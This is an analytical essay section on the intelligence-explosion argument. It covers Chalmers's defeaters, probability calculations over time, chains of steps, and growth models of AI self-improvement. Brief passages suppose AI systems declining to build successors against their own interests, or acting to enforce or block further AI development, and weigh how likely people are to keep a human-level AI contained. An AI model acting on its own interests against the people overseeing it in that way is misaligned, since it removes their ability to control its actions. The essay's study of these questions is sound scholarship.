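The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the extension premise needs only a small, finite amount of improvement. But by his definitions, AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one, so the premise needs a method that can take a machine from average human ability to beyond the highest. A method that allowed some easy improvements and then stalled with a machine about as clever as a good engineer would count as extendible but would never produce AI+.

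An opponent could also argue that people are already close to the highest intelligence possible, or that they can create minds as good as their own but no better. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, though he doesn't rule either out. It would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit so recently.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers took the comparison seriously. He suggested that no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better. The capacity of the human brain may also impose diminishing returns.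 Anyone who accepts the argument about AI but rejects this one has to explain the difference. A good candidate is that engineers can give a program more memory and processing power, whereas teachers must work with the brains their pupils have.

### What could stop it

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into situational ones, where circumstances get in the way, and motivational ones, where nobody wants to go on or somebody actively prevents it.

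The situational defeaters are disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers could not rule out a global war or a nanotechnology accident that ended technological progress before AI arrived. He also noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of a resource such as energy. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+, and that those systems would probably find new sources.

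He considered motivational defeaters the most likely. As the event approaches, most people may decide they don't want it, and governments may block it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also refuse to build successors, either because people designed them not to or because they concluded that successors would be against their own interests.

Chalmers gave no numbers for how likely defeaters were, and said only that it was far from obvious that there would be any. Because his premise allows centuries, a war that set technology back by fifty years would only delay AI. A disaster would have to be extreme to count as a defeater, though several centuries also leave plenty of time for one. A ban would have to hold almost everywhere for most of that time. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try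 to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Vinge relied on the same competitive pressure. Cadets may, however, be more inclined than most people to think about foreign rivals.

A ban might last longer if machines enforced it. Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would make the Singularity inevitable, and he thinks this may well be true if such a system comes first. If other AI+ systems already exist, they may be able to stop it. The outcome therefore depends on the goals of the first AI+ systems, which are very hard to predict.

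Lasting defeaters therefore look less likely than temporary ones. But anyone nearly certain of superintelligence has to put the combined chance of all lasting defeaters below 5 percent, and nothing in this discussion supports a figure that low.

The prediction could also fail in ways that the phrase "absent defeaters" doesn't cover. Chalmers lists structural obstacles, such as a ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns to each improvement. A structural obstacle makes one of the premises false because the capacity to build better machines was never there, whereas a defeater means the capacity exists but nobody uses it. The commentators disagreed about which to worry about more. According to Awret, the writer Pamela McCorduck thought structural failures more likely, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan took motivational ones seriously.

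Finally, correlation obstacles would arise if machines got better and better at programming but not at much else. Programming ability could then explode without any break in human history. Chalmers considers it an open question how closely different abilities are correlated, but he suspects that enough of them are for an explosion to be interesting.

### A conclusion with a condition

An acorn in good soil will grow into an oak tree, absent defeaters. This claim is true, but it describes only what an acorn is able to do. Most acorns never become oaks, because squirrels eat them or the seedlings die in the shade. Whether a particular acorn becomes an oak also depends on whether it meets defeaters like these.

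The conclusion that there will be AI++ absent defeaters is the same kind of statement. It means that people, and the machines they build, can produce superintelligence within centuries and will do so if nothing stops them. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds a probability that nothing will stop them. A reader who is certain of every premise but sees a 20 percent chance of a defeater should put the probability of AI++ at about 80 percent.

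Chalmers anticipated the objection that this condition makes the conclusion empty, equivalent to saying that the Singularity will happen unless it doesn't. He did not count everything that would prevent a Singularity as a defeater. A ceiling on intelligence, for example, would instead refute his argument. So the conclusion is a substantial claim about what is possible, not a prediction that the event will happen.

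Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one-half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or by 2040. He gave no figure for superintelligence. He wanted people to take the possibility seriously, which requires much less than near-certainty. In 2012 he wrote that even a 1 percent chance of a Singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

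Some readers took him to be claiming more. The philosopher Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, credits him with a simple argument that the Singularity is inevitable, and objects that it proves "both too much and too little". As Chalmers describes the objection, if a Singularity is likely, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings have probably created many simulated worlds, including ours. Those beings would then be likely to destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and so pose little danger to their creators.

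Prinz also suggested that people may destroy themselves by more ordinary means, such as weapons, disease or environmental damage. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not", and said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a Singularity absent defeaters. His argument can therefore be sound even if the Singularity never happens.

One commentator, the physicist Frank Tipler, argued that the laws of physics make a Singularity inevitable. He claimed that the universe must end in collapse, that the collapse can be consistent with those laws only if intelligent beings control it, and that no carbon-based life could survive long enough to do so. Chalmers said that he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but expected most physicists to question several of the steps. Even if Tipler's premises are all correct, they imply only that there will be intelligence that is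 not carbon-based, and it need not be any smarter than people are now.

The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Awret reports that Hanson accepted all three premises but relied on long-run historical and economic trends rather than Good's reasoning. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), and culture keeps adding to what people can do. Hanson argued that such growth would lead to superintelligence by itself. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce something like AI+ but nothing as far above us as we are above mice. Human civilisation has perhaps made a leap of that size before, but it took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers objected that Hanson gave no argument that another could happen in a few centuries.

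The calculation deals with the Flynn effect, but it is a weaker reply to Hanson's view that what matters is the ability of a whole civilisation, not that of any single mind. A civilisation's ability could grow much faster than IQ scores. If Hanson is right, there is a second route to superintelligence that doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis, though it requires historical trends to continue, and speed up, for centuries.

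Commentators on Chalmers's argument reached no consensus. He classed about four commentaries as wholeheartedly accepting that a Singularity is likely, eleven or so as leaning that way or at least sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as thoroughly sceptical. The commentators were people who wanted to write about the subject, so the proportions are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. Only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with his arguments in detail. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument's success might largely depend on it.

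## How unlimited time and a chain of steps change the probability

Defeaters such as a war or a ban look less troubling over thousands of years. They might delay the Singularity, but if it is possible and people never stop working on AI, it seems it must eventually happen. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued from "can happen" to "will happen" by appealing to competition between countries and companies. Unlimited time looks like a simpler basis for that conclusion.

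### Waiting long enough

Suppose the Singularity has the same chance p of happening in every year, and nothing can rule it out. The chance of n years in a row without it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability that it has happened by then is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If an event has the same chance of happening each year, the probability that it has happened approaches 1 as the years pass. At 2 percent a year, the probability passes 50 percent after 35 years, 95 percent after 149 and 99 percent after 228. At 0.1 percent a year, it takes about 3,000 years to reach 95 percent.

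The same arithmetic applies to human extinction, however. If humanity has a constant chance of dying out each year, it will almost certainly die out eventually, and if that happens first there will be no Singularity. A Singularity and extinction without one are both possible, but they can't both happen, so not everything possible happens if one waits long enough.

A better calculation needs two more numbers. Let q be the probability that the Singularity is impossible, or so difficult that nobody could ever bring it about. Let d be the chance each year that something prevents it permanently. If the Singularity is feasible, each year ends in one of three ways: it happens (p), something rules it out for good (d), or neither (1 − p − d). For it to happen in year k, there must be k − 1 years of neither and then a success, which has probability p(1 − p − d)<sup>k−1</sup>. Adding this up over all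 years gives p/(p + d), and the probability that the Singularity ever happens is

(1 − q) × p/(p + d)

If q is 5 percent, p is 2 percent and d is 0.1 percent, this comes to 0.95 × 0.02/0.021, or about 90 percent. Given enough time, a feasible Singularity will either happen or be permanently prevented. Because p is 20 times as large as d, the Singularity comes first in 20 cases out of 21.

| q (never feasible) | p (happens, per year) | d (prevented for good, per year) | Probability that it ever happens |
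|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 79% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 76% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.1% | 94% |
| 0% | 2% | 0.1% | 95% |

The first two rows give the same answer because only the ratio of p to d matters. If q is 5 percent, the total cannot exceed 95 percent whatever the value of p, and any risk of permanent prevention keeps it below that. If q is 1 percent, near-certainty requires p to be about 24 times d.

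### Where the three numbers could come from

Nobody has measured q, p or d. The best argument for a small q is about technology in general. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2007) conjectures that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the "Technological Completion Conjecture". He argues that if each step is feasible by itself, a long list of difficult steps is a reason to expect a long wait, but not failure. He asks people who doubt that a technology will ever arrive whether they mean that it won't arrive in 50 years, in 200 or in 10,000.

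Bostrom also describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but out of reach however long people tried. This could happen if it required an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors, so that engineers could neither build it by trial and error nor test its parts separately. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have, even though research continued. Both possibilities belong in q, while the conjecture's condition that research doesn't cease belongs in d. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability doesn't imply using it, so even if the conjecture is true, people might know how to build a self-improving AI and decide not to.

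A small q also relies on nobody having found a convincing obstacle. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that this kind of argument gets weaker the further ahead one looks. He applied the same standard to quantum computers, and never assumed that people could build them. This is a problem for anyone who defends the Singularity by allowing it more time, because a longer period gives engineers more chances to succeed but also makes the forecast depend more on things nobody knows yet.

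Bostrom reports two estimates of the risk of extinction that could be used for d. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity fails to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent, which is about 0.07 percent a year if the risk is constant. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, or about 0.7 percent a year. With q and p as before, the first figure gives an eventual probability of 92 percent and the second 71 percent. Neither is a good measure of d. Bostrom suspects that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He also counts superintelligent machines among the dangers, and if they killed everyone, the Singularity might already have happened. On the other hand, extinction figures leave out the possibility of a permanent ban.

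A constant p is the most doubtful assumption of the three. Suppose people think the problem is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a 4 percent chance of success each year, or very hard, with a 0.01 percent chance. The chance of success in the first year is then 2 percent, as before. But after fifty years without success, they should be almost 90 percent sure that the problem is very hard, and the chance for the following year falls to about 0.5 percent. Over a century, a constant 2 percent a year gives an 87 percent chance of success, whereas this mixture gives 50 percent. With q at 5 percent and d at 0.1 percent, replacing the constant p with this mixture lowers the probability that the Singularity ever happens from 90 to 51 percent, although the first-year chance is the same.

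The chance p could also fall because researchers use up the easy ideas or investors lose interest. If p starts at 2 percent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the eventual probability never gets above about 33 percent, even with q and d at zero and unlimited time. But faster computers and more researchers should increase p, and it may have been close to zero until somebody invented the necessary tools. So 90 percent could be too low or too high.

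### What a claim without a deadline gives up

No date can refute a prediction that the Singularity will happen eventually, though the event itself would confirm it. Someone who makes a hundred predictions without deadlines can build up successes but never failures, so we can't use the successes to judge how reliable that person is.

Vinge knew of a related criticism by the writer Charles Platt, that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising results within thirty years. The deadline in such a promise moves whenever somebody repeats it. Vinge wanted to avoid this, so he named the years 2005 and 2030. In 2026 his prediction has four years left, after which people can judge whether it was right.

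Evidence can still count against a claim that something will eventually happen. A century of failure would be a good reason to lower p or raise q, as in the example of the two versions of the problem. But the person making the claim has to agree to this, and can always reply that a century isn't long enough.

Claims that the Singularity will happen eventually are also a poor guide to decisions. The first two rows of the table both give an eventual probability of 90 percent, but the chance of it happening within thirty years is 43 percent in the first row and under 6 percent in the second, where everything is ten times slower. A government deciding whether to write emergency rules for AI, or a student choosing a career, needs to know which row is closer to the truth, and the eventual probability is the same for both.

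### Nielsen's three steps

*What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which Nielsen published in January 2011, has a deadline of 100 years. He was responding to people who dismissed the Singularity as nonsense, and wanted to see whether anyone could justify the very low probability this implied. Call his three steps A (human-level AI), B (rapid self-improvement) and C (the transformation of the world). Then

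P(C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

He regarded both ends of his range, 0.2 and 73 percent, as extreme. For more moderate views, he gave each of the first two steps a probability of 20 to 80 percent and the third 30 to 80 percent, which multiply to roughly 1 to 50 percent. He concluded that dismissing the Singularity required a deep and careful argument, which its critics had not supplied.

By the same equation, anyone who is nearly certain that the Singularity will happen must be nearly certain of every step. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 98.3 percent for the overall probability to be 95 percent, and about 99.7 percent for it to be 99 percent. One of Nielsen's readers thought 99 percent reasonable for the first step if civilisation survived, because he could not imagine reaching 2100 without at least an artificially grown brain. To reach 95 percent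 overall, he would still have needed about 98 percent for each of the other two steps.

Without a deadline, people get more attempts at building human-level AI, which can bring the probability of the first step close to 100 percent if such AI is feasible. More time helps the second step only if the obstacle is a fault in the early designs that later ones can avoid. If self-improvement always runs into diminishing returns, it will still do so in the year 5000. Even with the first step at 100 percent and the other two at 90, the highest values Nielsen considered reasonable, the product is 81 percent.

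### Too many steps

Nielsen's range depends on how many steps he counts. He gives each step a probability of at most 90 percent, so a chain of six steps could have a probability of no more than 53 percent.

One of his readers took this further and split the route to the Singularity into eight steps, including inventing the software, building the hardware, deciding to combine them and being willing to leave the program running. The reader argued that a reasonable person could give almost every step a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. If so, a sceptic could make the Singularity look as unlikely as they wanted.

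Yudkowsky named this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's three-part account of it. People forget to assume that all the earlier stages succeeded when they estimate the probability of each stage. They overlook other ways of reaching a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can bring any overall probability close to zero.

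Yudkowsky used the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who had listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. If Trump had even odds at each stage, his chance of passing all six would be less than 2 percent. But a candidate who gets through the first four has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth should go up. Yudkowsky believed people raise their estimate much less when they imagine the earlier victories than when they see them happen. Similarly, someone who doubts that human-level AI is possible should picture a world where those doubts turned out to be wrong before estimating what that AI would do next.

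jefftk was defending himself, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. He replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and could see only one likely route from freezing to revival. He admitted that his first version had contained so many categories of "other" failures that together they came to 75 percent. But he thought the method was sound. Companies routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will end up buying something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and he said that this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is only partly convincing, since a company can count how many visitors pass each stage, and nobody can do that for the Singularity.

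Nielsen had already given his own critics a similar reply. His equation follows from the definition of conditional probability whenever C requires B and B requires A, so it can't be the source of the error. A longer chain is also valid, but its probabilities have to be consistent with one another. Suppose a sceptic adds four steps between building a human-level AI and letting it operate freely, each with a probability of 50 percent. The combined probability is one in sixteen, which implies that people who build such a machine have an almost 94 percent chance of keeping it locked away. Nielsen thought this absurd, because people have almost never managed to contain an important technology for long. The reader mentioned nuclear weapons as a partial exception. Nielsen added that he had tried longer chains while writing the essay, and could not get the first step much below 10 percent without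 making some part of the argument implausible.

His test is a good one, and it can also be used against optimists. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps can combine several steps and check whether the resulting figure is believable. Giving every step 98.3 percent is consistent with probability theory, but anyone who does so has to explain how they know so much about each one.

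### More than one route

Nielsen's equation assumes that the world can't be transformed without rapid self-improvement. One reader disagreed, arguing that human-level AI would be software, so people could copy it without educating each copy and run it faster than a human brain. That might be enough to transform the world even if no machine became cleverer than a person.

The two routes can be combined in one calculation. Suppose human-level AI has a probability of 80 percent, and that if it arrives, the chance of rapid self-improvement is 50 percent. Suppose also that the world is transformed in 80 percent of the cases with rapid self-improvement, and in 40 percent of those without it. Then

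- through self-improvement: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 32 percent
- through copying and speed alone: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16 percent

The two routes can't both happen, so the total is 32 + 16 = 48 percent. Leaving out the second would understate the chance of a transformation by a third. But both routes begin with human-level AI, so adding more routes like these could never raise the total above the 80 percent probability of that first step. If the Singularity has to result from an intelligence explosion, only the first route counts, and the probability of the Singularity is still 32 percent. The other 16 percent is the chance that the world changes just as much for another reason.

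Vinge was confident partly because he saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. Besides AI, he thought it might come from computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the brain. He also said that the first three depend largely on better hardware, so a lasting halt in hardware progress would damage all three. Treating the routes as independent leads to the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy, because an enthusiast can raise the estimate by listing more routes as easily as a sceptic can lower it by listing more steps. For example, five independent routes with a 45 percent chance each would give a 95 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

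### The steps in 2026

Human-level AI within the century, one of Nielsen's three steps, has become much more likely since 2011. Nielsen stopped short of 99 percent because an unforeseen obstacle or a collapse of civilisation might prevent it, and both reasons are now weaker. AI agents can outperform human researchers on some open-ended problems, so an obstacle that rules out human-level AI altogether is less plausible. If the remaining wait is shorter, a collapse also has less time to happen first.

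Raising the first step to 97 percent and leaving the others unchanged moves the moderate range from 1–50 percent to about 6–62 percent, and the top of the wide range from 73 to 79 percent. For the overall probability to reach 95 percent, the second and third steps would still need to be about 99 percent likely each. AI's growing role in AI research also makes the second step more likely, but how much more depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

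## Whether self-improvement would accelerate or slow down

When an AI system improves itself, it becomes a better researcher, but it also uses up an improvement that was easy enough for it to find. Progress speeds up if the gain in ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next improvement, and slows down if it doesn't. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment and considered it the key issue in Good's argument. Good never discussed the question, and inferred an explosion directly from the ability of machines to design better machines.

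### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence increases a thousandfold in 73 generations. If every generation takes equally long to build, intelligence grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year.

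Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that it would take 20 years even if it doubled every two years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore assume faster growth.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

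Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

| Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | linear: the same amount each month |
| rises in proportion to intelligence | constant | exponential: the same percentage each month |
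| rises in proportion to intelligence | falls in proportion as intelligence rises | hyperbolic: a rising percentage each month, reaching infinity at a fixed date |

In Bostrom's hyperbolic example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow if human designers alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine then adds effort of its own, equal to theirs at the start and proportional to its intelligence after that. If I is intelligence as a multiple of its starting level, and t is time in months, then

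dI/dt = c × I × (1 + I), where c = (ln 2)/18

In the brackets, the 1 is the human effort and the I is the machine's. The I outside the brackets comes from falling recalcitrance. The solution is I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2<sup>t/18</sup>. The left side is below 1 for any finite I, and the right side reaches 1 at 18 months, so I grows without limit as t approaches 18 months.

Almost all of this depends on recalcitrance falling. If it stayed at its initial value, the equation would be dI/dt = c × (1 + I), and intelligence would only triple in the same 18 months.

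Growth could also be much slower than exponential. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes a machine whose rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. After time T, its intelligence is roughly T × log T, so going from T = 10 to T = 100 multiplies it by about twenty. The machine never stops improving itself, but its growth is only slightly faster than linear. The post's author, who has studied how much computers gain from extra resources, found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, and argued that this casts real doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

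### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard way to write down this contest between better researchers and harder problems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the capability of AI and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

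growth rate of A = k × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

where k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same, and any β above zero makes growth slow down as A rises.

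AI that does the research changes this, because R then rises with A. In the simplest case, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Progress can therefore accelerate even while ideas get steadily harder to find.

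Suppose that A starts out growing at a rate that would double it every year.

| λ − β | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time taken for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | twice the initial rate | 7.2 years |
| 0 | unchanged | 10 years |
| −0.1 | half the initial rate | 14.4 years |

In the top row, A approaches infinity as time nears 14.4 years, while in the bottom row it has grown about a thousandfold by then. This gap comes from a small difference in the exponents. After two years, A would have multiplied by 4.4 in the top row, 4.0 in the middle and 3.7 at the bottom, and nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to tell these apart with confidence.

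The infinity in the top row comes from treating improvement as continuous, but in practice AI developers have to train and test each new system. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models of this kind suggest. Growth could still produce an explosion without reaching infinity if it followed the curve for long enough.

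### What fixed computing power does

AI research requires both ideas and the computing power to test them. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. An AI system can become a better researcher overnight, but its developer needs much longer to build a data centre for more experiments.

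Let λ be 1 and β be 0.9, so that λ − β is +0.1, as in the top row. Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers' ability and computing power, so that R is the square root of their product. If ability rises with A but computing power is fixed, R rises only with the square root of A. The exponent then falls from 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 to 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and after ten doublings progress runs at a sixteenth of its initial rate instead of twice that rate.

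This example assumes that clever researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. If they couldn't at all, R would stop rising and the exponent would be −0.9. After ten doublings, progress would slow to about a five-hundredth of its initial rate.

On the other hand, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, so researchers can do more with a fixed supply of chips. That would help if small experiments were enough, but researchers may need larger ones as the best models grow. Cunningham and colleagues say this is unclear. They cite one attempt to estimate how far labour can replace computing power for experiments, and they describe it as inconclusive.

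Some better algorithms may also be useless without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is a model's capability, A the efficiency of its algorithms and T the computing power used to train it. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing, and C stays at T<sup>2</sup> until more computing power is used for training.

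More generally, if R is proportional to A<sup>φ</sup>, progress accelerates when φλ is greater than β. A shortage of chips lowers φ, and anything that lets AI bring more resources into research raises it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could keep growing fast enough. One is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and the other four are about growth.

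Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, leaving deeper and warier ones. Adjusted for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines won't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher.

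The semiconductor figures are weaker evidence against acceleration than they look. Over 43 years, chips went through about 21.5 doublings while research effort rose roughly 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If computers had been doing the research, and each doubling had made them more than 14 percent more effective at it, chip progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad rightly warns that even a slight decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but the growth in research effort compounds over the same cycles.

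Thorstad's next objection is that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit, but can't speed up the rest at all, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to have "growth spurts" for this reason. Code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, for example, can only get twice as efficient. A reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper replied that the inputs to AI aren't separate bottlenecks. Developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more data. This reply works where such substitutes exist, but there may be none for a training run that has to be large.

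Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits guarantee that growth will stop somewhere, but not that it will stop before machines far exceed human ability. Forethought estimates that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, could still rise by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude. Even if that is only half right, physics leaves ample room for an explosion, though that doesn't make one likely.

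Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

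The chess result depends on the scale, however, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 for the stronger player, and a lead of 800 points to 100 to 1. If a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a more capable AI system would be at AI research, and the condition for acceleration depends on that.

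### Chalmers and Turing

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability is fairly small, he pointed out, but Turing helped to design the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A single early success can't show that the thesis holds over many rounds of improvement, as an intelligence explosion requires.

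He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could restate the thesis about design ability alone, but the example would still fail, because Turing's computers couldn't design anything.

Bostrom's case for accelerating progress assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further gains, falls as intelligence rises. He based this on Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor numbers. That doubling would show gains getting easier if roughly constant effort had produced it, but the effort rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad therefore concludes that the historical record supports rising recalcitrance.

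He is right about both arguments, but this leaves the strength of the feedback loop unknown, not low. To find out whether φλ is greater than β, researchers have to measure how much effort AI progress takes and how much AI adds to that effort.

### Measuring the loop

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth estimated in 2025 that progress in AI software would slow down if research effort stayed the same, as the Jones model predicts for any β above zero. Forethought, the research group that published their report, judged it more likely than not that software progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated the research. Both can be true because AI can add to research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

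In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues attempted a rough calculation for the present day. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs:

- the return to research, λ/β, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
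- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point
- the number of ECI points gained from better algorithms

To calculate the return to research, they use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. AI companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips have each also roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. From the relationship between computing power and ECI scores, they infer that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. The loop is then strong enough if each point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Over 4.5 points this compounds to nearly a doubling, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency must roughly double research effort.

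The productivity gain is the hardest number to find. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way.

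They think fourfold is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers gave gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. But the estimate of threefold algorithmic progress is also uncertain, and the other estimates they list include one of tenfold a year. The table shows how these choices affect the strength of the loop, holding everything else in their calculation constant.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI doubles productivity | Loop strength if AI quadruples it |
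|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the last figure is above 1, and it combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with a productivity gain that is probably overstated. Most of the table therefore supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion, but changing one disputed input is enough to reverse it.

Their 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the true figure has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a recent ECI point adds more to research than an earlier one did, the loop is stronger now than the average suggests. Scarce computing power would tend to weaken the loop.

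The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in the same month, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar result if AI helps researchers less than Anthropic's engineers believe. With threefold algorithmic progress and a productivity gain of only 1.4-fold, the loop strength is 0.14, about seven times too weak.

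Naam divides self-improvement into five types, ranging from AI that makes human researchers more productive, through increasingly autonomous systems that still face diminishing returns, to a runaway loop. He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's own record of research tasks, in which its models succeeded without help 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. This is evidence that full automation isn't close, but not much evidence about what would happen after it, which is what Forethought was judging.

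In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam found that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little on the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the Jones model, this means a low λ. If λ is 0.3, a thousand times as many agents make progress only about eight times as fast. Naam compares the experiments and the hypothetical models at a hundred agents, then extends the curves to a billion. That is a very long extrapolation, and he admits that there is less experimental data than he would like.

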